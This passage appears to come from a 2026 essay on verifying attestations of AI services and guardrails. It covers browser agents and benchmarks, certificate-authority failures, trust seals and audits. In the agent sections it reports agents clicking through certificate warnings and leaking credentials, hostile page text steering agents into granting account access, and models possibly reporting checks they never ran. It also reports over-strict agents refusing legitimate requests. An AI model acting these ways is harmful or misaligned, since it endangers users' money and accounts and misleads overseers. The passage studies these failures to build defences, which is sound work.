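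This fault mattered only during an attack. An app that had it worked normally with honest servers, so neither its users nor its developers had any reason to suspect a problem. App makers who add attestation checks should therefore test them with forged and altered proofs, as Jin and colleagues did, because an app can connect successfully even when its check doesn't work.

An attestation also gives programmers more to get wrong than a certificate does. Phala, a company that sells access to AI models through an attested gateway, warns in its documentation that ordinary HTTP clients (the programs developers normally use to call a web service) do not verify the gateway's attestation or the signed receipt for each response. A proper verifier has to do all of this:

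- obtain a fresh attestation and test it;
- before sending anything, make sure that the connection uses a key named in that attestation;
- fetch the receipt and check its signature;
- match the hashes in the receipt with the exact bytes of the request and the response;
- test the separate evidence about the server that ran the model.

Even then, the verifier needs a list of approved versions from an independent source to know that somebody has reviewed the gateway's software. Phala supplies software that does the verification, but a developer who uses an ordinary client instead gets the same answers from the same models, with no sign that the verification was skipped.

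Checking an attestation adds too little delay to justify leaving the check out. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design similar to Apple's, before sending a prompt the user's software tests the attestation's signature, compares its contents with a policy, and confirms that the server's encryption key belongs to the attested machine. Together these three checks take about 1.5 milliseconds. Producing the attestation takes about two seconds, but the software can reuse it for several minutes.

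The policy is harder to get right. The OpenPcc prototype accepts machines whose status is "OutOfDate", which means that they lack recent security updates. A lenient client like this accepts machines with known weaknesses and reports that the check has passed, just as a stricter client would for an updated machine. But the stricter client would cut users off whenever a cloud company was slow to install an update.

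For years, browsers made a similar compromise over revoked certificates. They checked with the certificate authority whether a certificate was still valid, but accepted it if they got no response, because the authorities' servers were often slow or down. An attacker who could intercept the connection could also block this check. An AI app that treats an unreachable attestation service as a pass would have the same weakness. If the app instead refuses to run without a response, it will stop working whenever the service is down.

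### Services that check themselves

Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, so a full check has to cover the GPU as well as the processor. In the system that Shiina and colleagues published in November 2026, the AI service, not the user's software, examines the GPU's evidence.

The program that checks the GPU is part of the software that the processor's attestation measures, so the user's software can confirm that the right checking program is there. The model starts only after the GPU has passed. The user therefore relies on the quality of a known program rather than on the provider's word. But if that program has a flaw, the user's software won't catch it, because it never receives the GPU's evidence.

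Apple has taken a similar step. One entry on the contents page of Apple's security guide, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, describes Private Cloud Compute servers that validate other servers' attestations for the user's device. An AI agent's task may involve several servers, and the phone might not know in advance which ones.

The OpenPcc paper makes the broader objection to PCC that whoever runs a service should not also vouch for it. On PCC's original hardware, Apple makes the chips, issues their certificates, runs the servers and writes the software that does the checking. OpenPcc relies on Intel and NVIDIA to vouch for the hardware because neither runs the AI service. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors on Google Cloud partly meets the objection, though Apple still approves the software and writes the client.

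The objection matters less for iPhone owners, because they already trust Apple's operating system with everything on their phones. A dishonest Apple could send out an update that skipped the comparison, but it could also send out one that copied the emails straight from the phone. Letting the operating system check the servers as well therefore requires little extra trust. The check guards against rogue employees, intruders and careless changes in the data centre, rather than against a dishonest Apple. A fake check would also leave traces on a huge number of phones. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says that the company has released the checking program's source code, and Dittmar and colleagues examined the version installed on the devices.

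### A web page that displays "verified"

These reassurances do not apply to a chatbot on a web page. Prem, a company that sells confidential AI services, advertises attestation that is "verified directly in your browser", with no intermediary to trust. But a browser runs whatever code a page supplies, so if the provider's page contains both the chatbot and the code that checks it, the provider is checking itself.

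Suppose a provider wanted to deceive the investor with the $20,000. Its server could send the investor's browser a version of the page that skipped the test and displayed "verified". The next visitor, and the investor the next day, would get the version that runs the test. Browsers download a page's code again as needed, usually without comparing it with a public log, so the false version might leave no trace.

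A check run by the provider's own web page can still protect users from other attackers. An outside cloud company might be able to tamper with the model's server but not the page, and working code on the page would then detect the tampering. But many users will take "verified" to mean that they needn't trust the provider, when they still have to trust it to supply code that does the check properly.

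The checking code must come from a source other than the provider being checked to be independent, or at least stay fixed long enough for outsiders to examine it. The options differ in who can change the code and how much users have to do.

| Where the check runs | Who can change it | What the user must do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's web page | The provider, at any visit | Nothing | The provider can fake the result for one person |
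| Provider's installed app | The provider, through an update | Install the app | The provider still writes the check, though researchers can examine copies |
| Separate app | Its developer | Find it, install it and connect it to the service | Few people will bother |
| Browser extension | Its developer | Find it and install it | Few people will bother, and it may be able to read the conversation |
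| Browser or operating system | Its maker | Nothing | It needs a common format and a list of accepted measurements |

A browser extension can be built quickly and work with existing websites. In 2022 Meta released one called Code Verify, which compares the code of WhatsApp's web page with a hash kept by another company, Cloudflare. This directly addresses the problem of a site serving different code to one visitor. But people have to hear of the extension and install it, and those who do would probably have been careful anyway. A separate app has the same limitation. Phala's verification software has the further limitation that Phala itself supplies it, so its independence depends on outsiders inspecting it.

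A feature built into the browser would reach everyone, as certificate checks do. Besides checking the server, the browser would have to either check the page's code or display the reply itself, because the code could receive a properly attested reply and show the user different text. Brave's assistant Leo has an advantage here because no outside web page displays its replies.

Browser makers have had little reason to build a general feature for checking model attestations, since the large providers that Ansari surveyed offered none. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog, argues that the infrastructure for attestation "does not work at scale", but praises PCC as a good use of the technology. PCC avoids many of the difficulties because one company decides the format, the log and what the phone accepts. A browser that checked dozens of AI services would need agreement among competing companies.

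For the investor, the Telegram app is the obvious place for the check. The bot's developer did not write the app and cannot change it, and the app has the exact text it is about to display, so it could test each reply before showing it. Telegram would first have to decide which guardrails' measurements to accept, and whether to let bots without a proof give financial advice.

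## Whether AI agents can check on a user's behalf

If Telegram never builds such a check, the investor could have an AI agent question the bot and test its proofs. An agent seems well suited to this because it can read the 6,000-character document that most people can't get through, and it could handle formats that an app's developers never planned for. It also doesn't get bored, unlike the people in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, who caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. When agents get information from other agents, no person is there to look at a badge.

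Agents can also tolerate stricter checks than people can. Suppose an agent collects 500 replies a day and one honest reply in 1,000 fails its check. A false alarm every two days would annoy a person, but an agent can ask again.

All of this assumes that the agent acts on a failed check. In one design, an ordinary program tests the attestation and withholds any reply that fails, and the language model cannot override it. In the other, the model reads the result and decides whether to continue. A model can consider circumstances that a fixed rule ignores, but it can also reason its way into continuing when it should stop.

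### Eight browser agents and a bad certificate

The closest evidence on what agents do in practice comes from website certificates. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight products in which a language model operates a web browser for the user. They asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a page that linked to two other sites, one of which had a self-signed certificate, which no certificate authority vouches for. The user had never mentioned that site, so the agent had no reason to think the user trusted it. In a separate test, they told each agent to summarise a harmless page that Google lists as dangerous so that people can test phishing warnings.

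| Agent | Maker | Self-signed certificate | Phishing test page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic | Refused to visit | Warning |
| Claude Computer Use | Anthropic | Asked the user | Warning |
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | Did not load the site | No warning |
| Comet | Perplexity | Refused to visit | No warning |
| Nova Act | Amazon | Refused to visit | No warning |
| Project Mariner | Google | Asked the user | No warning |
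| Director | Browserbase | Went ahead; no warning appeared | No warning |
| Browser Use | Browser Use | Went ahead despite a warning | No warning |

Director and Browser Use both reached the untrusted site, but for different reasons. Director's browser displayed no warning, while in Browser Use the warning appeared and the model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, clicked through it, even though the task was only to get the price of a pair of dress shoes. Anthropic's own two products stopped at the same kind of warning, which suggests that the software and instructions around a model matter as well as the model, though the model versions may have differed.

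The missing phishing warnings were also due to the software. The two agents that showed a warning had inherited it from the browser they were built on. Ukani and colleagues suspect that many of the faults they found arose when developers switched off or altered parts of a browser without understanding their purpose. Browsers contain millions of lines of code, and the companies that build agents often have little experience with them. These faults can leave users less safe than they would be without an agent. A user's own browser would have warned them about a fake bank site, but if an agent asks them to log in to one, they may assume that it has checked the site.

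The study reports one outcome for each agent and test, so it can't show how often an agent behaves that way. It also describes products as they were in the autumn of 2025. By 2 December, Perplexity had fixed Comet's missing phishing warning. Amazon and Google were still investigating theirs, OpenAI and Browserbase had dismissed the reports, and Browser Use had not answered. Anthropic had asked for more information about the case in which its model clicked through.

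### Newer models on simulated pages

The closest thing to a retest in 2026 is *CredLeakBench*, a benchmark by Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026). They gave seven models invented passwords and asked them to log in to invented services. Half of the login pages were unsafe in one of eight ways, such as a misspelt address or a certificate warning before the form. The researchers counted a leak whenever a model submitted account information to an unsafe page. In a quarter of the tests, the models had a tool that compared the page's address with the service's official one.

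| Model | Leaks after a certificate warning | Leaks on an unencrypted page | Leaks on all unsafe pages, no help | The same, with the address tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 88% | 31% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 91% | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 50% | 88% | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 56% | 88% | 72% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56% | 94% | 64% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 84% | 87% | 39% |
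| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 81% | 84% | 63% |

The models' handling of certificate warnings ranged from perfect to very poor, so a user could not assume that an agent would heed one. The simulator only described the warning in text, and a real browser might have made the warning harder to bypass. The user had also asked the models to log in, which probably encouraged them to continue. When the task was only to sort an inbox, the five commercial models leaked after at most 13 per cent of certificate warnings.

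Nearly all the models failed on unencrypted pages, where the address was correct but someone on the network could have read the password. The address tool would not have helped, because it compared only addresses. Unencrypted pages made up 12.5 per cent of the unsafe ones, the same rate at which the two Claude models still leaked with the tool. An agent could make a similar mistake with an attestation if it saw that the measurement matched but overlooked an expired signature.

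When the user asked GPT-5-mini to check the address first, its leak rate fell from 60 to 9 per cent, but it also failed to complete 47 per cent of logins to genuine pages, up from none. The benchmark counts stopping to ask a question as a failure. Gemini 3.6 Flash became more careful without losing any genuine logins, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

The agents were also bad at finding another way to complete a task. In a further test, an email about a real task contained a phishing link, but the agent could find the service's real address elsewhere. The most successful model logged in safely in 28 per cent of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never completed the task, and mostly flagged the problem. An agent that is supposed to retry after a failed guardrail proof may therefore need the retry written into its software.

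### Taking the decision away from the model

The benchmark's results came from models that could ignore a tool's output. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) compared a written rule with a check that the model could not override. The attack used misleading text on a web page to get a browser agent to give an outsider access to the user's account. Without any defence, it succeeded in all 73 runs. When the agent was instructed that only the user's own request could authorise such access, seven of ten attempts still succeeded with Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model Hossen tried the instruction on.

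Hossen then had the service check each request against a list of what the user's task allowed, which was fixed before the agent started. The agents fell for the text just as often as before, but the service rejected all 70 requests that resulted. It also let through all 73 requests that users had actually made.

How well a fixed check works depends on its list of requirements. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents in which a coordinating model turned the user's request into such a list. A program signed the list and later tested the team's decision against it, while a second language model judged the same decisions from the same information. With the small model Qwen3-8B, 61 decisions broke a requirement. The program caught 48 of them and raised far fewer false alarms than the judging model, which caught 36. With gpt-oss-20b, only four decisions broke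 a requirement, and the two methods did equally well.

The program missed 13 bad decisions because the coordinating model had written the requirements down wrongly. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the program missed none. Signing stopped anyone from altering the list afterwards, but it did not ensure that the list was correct to begin with. Guardrail proofs depend in the same way on the list of accepted measurements. An agent that asked a bot which measurement to expect, or copied it from the bot's website, could do the comparison correctly and still be using a value chosen by a swindler.

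Strictness also made Chen and colleagues' system less useful. It refused 40 per cent of requests when there was no attacker and completed none when someone tampered with the lists. An agent checking attestations should need to refuse less often, because it can compare hashes without interpreting what the user meant.

An agent can also lose the result of a check when it stores it in memory. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, asked models to approve or refuse risky actions that came with a note from another agent saying they were authorised. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9 per cent of the actions when the note was marked "unverified" and 98 per cent when it was not. The mark can disappear without anyone removing it on purpose. When Hu had models compress such notes for storage, between 36 and 90 per cent of the compressed versions, depending on the model, no longer conveyed that the claim was unverified.

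These were mostly small, older models, and newer ones may take better notes. But telling a model to distrust unverified claims did not reliably solve the problem. Some models stayed vulnerable, and others began refusing legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing each claim's status as structured data attached to the claim, so that the status doesn't depend on a summary's wording.

A model might also report a check that it never ran. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a remedy in which the software around the model runs each tool and signs a receipt for the result. The model never has the signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt.

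### Receipts from other agents

Several proposals extend signed receipts to messages between agents. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to pay a refund and adds that a person approved it. The second agent can confirm who sent the message, but the sender may be mistaken or under an attacker's influence. Ghosh's protocol therefore attaches records from a log that the sender cannot write to. The receiving agent's software tests them and gives each claim one of three results:

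- **proven**, if records made by someone other than the sender establish it;
- **unproven**, if the evidence is missing or is only the sender's word;
- **failed**, if the evidence is malformed or contradicts the claim.

By this standard, the Telegram bot's "tee_verified: true" line is an unproven claim, no matter how often the bot repeats it. The attestation document it is based on could count as proof, because the hardware signs that document.

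Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a lie. The software rejected 626 of the lies and marked another 76 as unproven. It accepted the other ten, all of which cited something that had been true earlier, such as a test that a program passed before somebody changed the code. Checking a message took about a millisecond. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, and assumed that the service keeping the log was honest.

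Evidence about guardrails can also go out of date. A proof tied to one reply doesn't cover the next, but an agent might stop checking a bot because it passed last month. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes that the receiver either deny a request or treat the matter as uncertain when evidence of an agent's authority is missing, stale or revoked. *Pramana* (2026), another proposed protocol, sets a deadline for each check and marks a claim as unverifiable if no result arrives in time.

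If the investor's agent asked the Telegram bot for advice, the agent's software would send a fresh question, wait for the reply and the proof, and run the three tests on the signature, the measurement and the hash. It would take the accepted measurements from a source that the bot does not control. It would store "proven", "unproven" or "failed" with the reply before showing the reply to the model. This order matters because a reply can contain text meant to manipulate the agent, and that text cannot influence the model until the model reads it. Even a reply with a valid proof might contain such text, since the guardrail may have missed it.

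Agents from different companies would need a common format for these checks. *AI Identity* (2026) found that standards for checking agents' records across organisations were emerging but none had been broadly adopted. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) lists a draft on combining agents' action records with hardware attestation, which one person had submitted to the internet's main standards body but no working group had adopted. As its title indicates, the paper also reports a flaw in how example schemes for an open-source verifier check that attestations are recent, so agents that share a verifier could share its mistakes.

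### Who checks the agent

The company that makes an agent may also sell the service the agent is checking. Google makes both Project Mariner and the Gemini models. Amazon makes Nova Act, and Amazon hardware signs the proofs in Jin and colleagues' system. Such a company could favour itself without faking anything, by choosing defaults that would look reasonable. Its agent could accept an out-of-date proof from the company's own service and reject one from a competitor, or ask the user to confirm only when the competitor's proof is missing.

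iPhone users similarly rely on Apple's software to check Apple's claims, but researchers can inspect the installed program for code that ignores a mismatch. A bias in a language model is harder to find because no line of code contains it. A fixed check avoids this difficulty, especially if the agent keeps the original proofs so that someone else's software can test them again. For claims about what agents can do, *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) likewise recommends evidence that others can rerun over an authority's word. Outsiders could also test an agent for bias by sending it identical faulty proofs, some under its maker's name and some under a competitor's, and comparing its responses.

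Makers also have commercial reasons to release agents before they are safe. In Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*, the security researcher Franziska Roesner says that companies are "pushing out these browsers because they're under competitive pressure". For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents early in the year. Ordinary browsers stop one website from reading another's content. In several of the seven, an agent could read across that barrier, so the protection depended on how well the agent resisted hostile text. The researchers demonstrated a full attack on one browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and found that three others had the preconditions for one.

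An attestation check that relies on the model's judgement would have the same weakness. An attacker could claim on a web page that the check is broken, that an update is under way or that the user has already agreed. The bank customers who logged in despite a missing picture accepted a similar excuse.

Users also need evidence of what their own agent did, and the agent's log is a poor source because "the witness is also the suspect" (Sokolov, 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*). Sokolov suggests combining the log with a hardware attestation of the machine that wrote it. A reviewer could then see when an action looks authorised but the machine was running different software from what its operator claimed. Sokolov has tried this only on emulated hardware.

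*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an agent contacts sign receipts instead. If the investor's agent moved money, the brokerage would sign a record and publish it in a transparency log, encrypted so that only the investor could read it. The agent's maker could not forge this record. But an agent that skipped a check would leave no receipt for it, and a service could collude with the agent's operator. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

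### What to decide, refuse or pass on

An agent that referred every doubtful case to its user would bring back the permission prompts that people stop reading. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that software should ask only about what it could not verify. A small trial in *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) suggests that this can keep the number of questions low. A fixed program screened an agent's browser actions. It allowed none of the 85 unsafe actions and 30 of the 35 harmless ones. It referred the other five harmless ones to the user because it could not verify the website.

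For guardrail proofs, the division could look like this:

| Result of the check | Little at stake | Hard to undo, or a lot at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | Use the reply | Use the reply, but ask before acting if the user would expect it |
| Unproven | Use the reply and keep the label | Look for a bot with a proof; if there is none, ask the user |
| Failed | Discard the reply and try again, then try another bot | The same, and tell the user if every attempt fails |

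Fixed code should handle the bottom row, because the model can't determine why a proof failed any more than a user can, and ignoring the failure is the quickest way to finish the task. The model can reasonably help with the middle row, where the right answer depends on what the user wants the reply for. A fixed rule should still cover obvious cases there, such as payments above a certain amount, because a hostile page might otherwise get the model to treat $20,000 as a small sum.

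What the agent asks the user also matters. Project Mariner and Claude Computer Use asked the user what to do about the self-signed certificate, which most people don't know. The investor can't explain a mismatched measurement either, but knows how much money they can afford to lose. A useful question would be "This bot can't show that it ran a safety filter. Do you still want to move $20,000 on its advice?"

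The user often won't be there to answer, since people use agents partly so they can do something else. An agent that gets no reply should leave the money where it is.

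## Auditors, researchers and platforms that decide what should be trusted

Somebody has to keep the list of measurements that apps and agents accept, which means judging whether each guardrail works well enough.

The judgement depends partly on whose interests come first. Suppose 1 per cent of a bot's draft replies are unsafe and its developer can choose between two filters. Filter A misses 46 per cent of unsafe replies, as Llama Guard 3 did in Jin and colleagues' test, and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of safe ones. Filter B misses 10 per cent and wrongly blocks 5 per cent. All these figures except the 46 per cent are invented.

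| In 10,000 draft replies | Unsafe replies that get through | Safe replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 46 | 99 |
| Filter B | 10 | 495 |

Filter B stops 36 more unsafe replies than Filter A but also blocks 396 more safe ones, which is 11 needless refusals for each additional unsafe reply stopped. Anyone who thinks an unsafe reply does more harm than 11 needless refusals should prefer B. A developer who loses customers over refusals and seldom bears the consequences of bad advice may well prefer A.

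Several kinds of institution could keep the list. This is a rough comparison, and individual cases vary a lot.

| Who decides | Access | Skill | Incentive | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditors | Internal records and staff, within a contract | Strong on procedures | The company they audit pays them | Can refuse to give a favourable opinion |
| Independent researchers | Published material, or whatever a company offers | Often very high | Reputation, curiosity, rewards for finding bugs | Publicity |
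| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Uneven | Public duty and political pressure | Fines and bans |
| Owners of browsers, operating systems and app stores | Public records, plus what they demand as a condition of entry | High | Keeping their users safe, though some sell AI themselves | Can cut a provider off from all their users |
| Large customers | What they can negotiate | Uneven | Their own losses and liability | Can withhold payment, sue or leave |

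Website certificates have put most of these institutions to the test over many years.

### Who finds failing certificate authorities

Browser makers accept a certificate authority only if it undergoes regular audits, which the authority pays for. As far as the public record shows, auditors exposed none of these five well-known failures.

| Authority | What went wrong | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
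| DigiNotar, 2011 | Intruders issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites | A Gmail user in Iran |
| CNNIC, 2015 | It let an unfit company issue certificates for any website | Google |
| WoSign, 2015 | It gave certificates for whole domains to people who controlled only a subdomain | A university web administrator who received one by accident |
| Entrust, 2024 | It repeatedly broke the rules and was slow to revoke faulty certificates | Browser makers and volunteers, through public incident reports |
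| eMudhra, 2026 | It used private keys that anyone could calculate | A researcher known only as Wayne |

The Gmail user found the DigiNotar certificate because Chrome had a built-in record of the keys that Google's own sites should use. Chrome showed a warning where other browsers would have accepted the certificate, and the user asked about it on a Google help forum. DigiNotar had passed its audits, and it had discovered the break-in weeks earlier without disclosing it.

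On 30 April 2025, the Indian company eMudhra created eight intermediate certificates in a single key ceremony, a scripted procedure for generating keys. According to Generator Labs' *The eMudhra CA Keys Anyone Could Calculate* (2026), a private key of this type should be a random number about 116 digits long. None of eMudhra's eight keys had more than three digits, and one was the number 4. Anyone could have calculated them in milliseconds from the certificates, which were public all along, and then impersonated any website.

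An early warning came in May 2025, when eMudhra published lists of revoked certificates whose signatures did not match six of the new intermediates. Sectigo, a rival authority that had also vouched for the intermediates, emailed eMudhra about the mismatch, but eMudhra's filters quarantined the message. After a second email, eMudhra signed the lists again and blamed a manual process (Mozilla Bugzilla, *eMudhra*, 2025). The new signatures matched because eMudhra had made them with the weak keys. The record shows no further questions before it closed, so apparently nobody asked why eMudhra had a second set of keys.

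In October 2026 Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with all eight private keys and sent it to the browser makers. Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) publishes the signatures with instructions for testing them. Only someone who had the keys could have produced those signatures, so nobody had to trust an anonymous stranger's claim.

Openness let an outsider with no access to eMudhra find the fault, but nearly 18 months passed before anyone did the calculation, which takes milliseconds. Developers who publish a guardrail's code also let outsiders look for faults, but outsiders may be just as slow to do so. Reading the code for weaknesses is also much harder than calculating those keys.

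Audits have missed problems. Mozilla (2025) reports that several audit reports did not cover all the required certificates. SSLMate, a company that sells certificate tools, notes that WoSign's annual audit did not mention the subdomain incident. It also describes a flaw in the system for issuing certificates at Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority. A formal security audit had missed the flaw, but SSLMate's founder found it before the service opened.

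This record is somewhat unfair to auditors because it omits problems that authorities fixed quietly after an audit. Auditors can also watch procedures that outsiders never see. But audits are infrequent, and Unmitigated Risk says that "Code ships daily. Audits happen annually." A developer that updated a guardrail every two weeks would deploy 26 versions between annual audits.

### How browser makers withdraw trust

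Browser makers usually decide what happens to a failing authority, no matter who finds it. Chrome's team received Wayne's report at 18:05 UTC on 17 October and took 100 minutes to block the six keys used for websites. Mozilla finished blocking the intermediates in Firefox within three hours of receiving the report. Apple and Microsoft followed over the next three days. Browser users did not have to install or decide anything.

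Google then considered whether to keep trusting eMudhra's other certificates. By the end of October, eMudhra had announced that it would leave the website-certificate business and had appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an outside reviewer, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). Neither step satisfied Google's team, which explains in Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the known weak keys. Chrome therefore rejects eMudhra certificates first logged after 16 November 2026. Google did not need a court or regulator to make this decision, and it was up to eMudhra to prove that the danger was limited.

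In *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)*, Serrano, Hadan and Camp analysed more than 1,300 incidents and found several certificate authorities (CAs) whose business models put selling certificates ahead of following the rules. They wanted browser makers to use their power against such CAs. According to Help Net Security's *Analysis reveals the most common causes behind mis-issued SSL/TLS certificates*, they noted that browser makers "can end the business of a CA" by their own decision.

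Past penalties can put pressure on other authorities. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large and long-established authority, after years of rule-breaking and broken promises to improve. When Microsoft later failed to revoke faulty certificates on time, a commenter in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* pointed out that Entrust's removal had begun with a similar event and asked whether Microsoft still hoped to remain trusted. Microsoft's position is awkward because it also maintains one of the main lists of trusted authorities, so it judges others on rules it may break itself.

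Cutting off an authority also hurts websites that did nothing wrong. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links to complaints that two Indian government sites, one of them for registering small businesses, no longer loaded. Chrome limited the damage by blocking the dangerous keys at once but still accepting older certificates that did not depend on them. The public logs make this distinction enforceable, since an authority cannot backdate a certificate without also faking the logs' signed timestamps. A guardrail list could work the same way, rejecting a version with a serious hole immediately but giving developers a few months to replace one that was only out of date.

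The browser makers' decision did not protect all software. Generator Labs showed that an ordinary Linux server running curl or Python still accepted one of the compromised intermediates after Firefox and Chrome had blocked it. AI agents that fetch pages with such tools could have remained exposed after browser users were safe. Generator Labs also notes that a forged certificate shown only to software that does not check the public logs would not have appeared in them, so nobody can prove that the keys went unused.

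Browser makers can also raise the standard when nobody has done anything wrong. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Google announced that it intends to make Chrome stop trusting a common type of certificate authority key, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. The change is part of a faster move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Websites that depend on such a key have 102 days from the announcement to get a new certificate, after which Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

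The owner of a guardrail list would need the same power to remove entries, because filters become less effective as attackers learn to get past them. Llama Guard 3, for example, might have qualified for the list in 2024 but no longer qualified by 2026.

Browser makers have a fairly good reason to be strict, since unsafe browsing reflects badly on them and selling certificates is at most a small part of their business. The same companies would be less neutral about AI. Google and Microsoft sell AI models, and Apple builds its own AI features into its devices. Any of them could keep a competitor's guardrail off the list and call it a safety decision. They could reduce suspicion of this by publishing their criteria and explaining each rejection, as they do for certificate authorities. It also helps that outsiders can compare decisions across the four main certificate lists, run by Apple, Google,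 Microsoft and Mozilla.

### Seals that attract the wrong websites

A list can do harm if its owner accepts nearly everyone who applies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with websites that had none. He used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam and harmful downloads. The sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy.

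Edelman's explanation for why those sites were worse is adverse selection, which here means that the sites keenest to get a seal were the ones with most to hide. The seal itself did not make them worse. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot, and TRUSTe did little to check whether applicants deserved one.

Suppose there are 10,000 websites, of which 500 are dishonest. One in ten honest sites applies for a seal, and so do three in ten dishonest ones. All honest applicants pass.

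| How strict the issuer is | Dishonest share of sites with the seal | Dishonest share of sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 150 of 1,100 (13.6%) | 350 of 8,900 (3.9%) |
| Rejects 90% of dishonest applicants | 15 of 965 (1.6%) | 485 of 9,035 (5.4%) |

Let *a*ₕ and *a*ₔ be the shares of honest and dishonest sites that apply, and *s* the share of dishonest applicants that the issuer approves. The seal is evidence of honesty only if *s* · *a*ₔ < *a*ₕ. In this example, the issuer has to reject more than two thirds of dishonest applicants. If it rejects fewer, users would do better to avoid sites with the seal.

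Issuers may have little reason to be that strict, because they earn a fee for each seal. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the yearly rechecks it promised, and the company paid $200,000 to settle. Certificate authorities also take fees from the websites they certify, but browser makers, who do not share those fees, can put an authority out of business.

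Guardrail proofs could attract the wrong developers in the same way, because a swindler can get valid proofs for a weak filter. An enclave like the one in Jin and colleagues' experiment costs about $139 a month, which is little to a swindler trying to take the investor's $20,000. If users trusted any bot with a valid proof, swindlers would have more reason to get one than established banks would. A strict list would prevent this if its owner did not depend on fees from the developers it approved.

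### Tying a test score to the model in use

The owner of such a list would need reliable evidence about how well each guardrail or model performs. A developer can report a good score for one model and then serve another. *Attestable Audits* describes a system that prevents this and also keeps both the model and the test questions secret:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
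2. The auditor loads the test into a TEE, and the developer loads the model. Both arrive encrypted, so the developer cannot train the model on the questions and the auditor cannot copy the model.
3. The test runs. The hardware signs a document that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the document goes into a transparency log.
4. When the service starts, another enclave fetches that document and hashes the model that the developer has loaded. If the hashes differ, it refuses to run.
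5. Each reply comes with an attestation linking the model, its score, the user's prompt and the reply.

The researchers built a prototype with a small Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. The prototype was very slow because Amazon's enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU). It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and 12 cents on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. The paper's summary gives the increase as 21.7 times, which matches a comparison with the same kind of processor without an enclave. The researchers expect a version that uses protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. That extra cost hardly matters for an occasional test, but few providers would pay it on every reply.

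The memory limits also forced the researchers to test a compressed copy of the model, which got 51.4 per cent of answers right on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model. The system can prove that the copy came from a particular original, so a developer can have the copy tested and serve the original. But the score applies only to the copy, and the original may behave differently.

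The test questions stay secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, but this also keeps users from judging whether the test was any good. They have to trust the auditor and the regulator that appointed it. A model might also behave differently in a test than in use, and a matching hash would not reveal that.

### What outsiders can inspect at Apple

Apple lets researchers and paid auditors examine Private Cloud Compute, but they see different parts of it. Researchers can read the log and the published code, and can run the server software on a Mac in a test environment Apple supplies.

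Researchers cannot watch Apple prepare its servers, so Apple hired the accounting firm EY to audit the process. EY's report of 25 June 2026 covers the year to 30 April. Apple must issue each server a certificate before it can handle users' data. Staff from three separate Apple teams must take part in the key ceremony, and each server must pass five checks, including one on whether its hardware is genuine. EY concluded that Apple's controls over this process were effective. The audit is useful because the failure at eMudhra was a badly run key ceremony.

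The report covers little else. EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme. It did not examine the physical security of the data centres that Apple rents from other companies. The audited year also ended before Apple announced it would run some of the work on Google's machines.

EY wrote the report for Apple's management, members of an Apple programme for security researchers, and Apple's business customers, not for ordinary users. Anyone else who reads it must agree not to rely on it and to compensate EY for claims arising from their use of it. Such terms are common in auditing, but they mean that iPhone owners could not hold EY responsible if the report were wrong.

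### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun giving outside specialists more access than a published program allows. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

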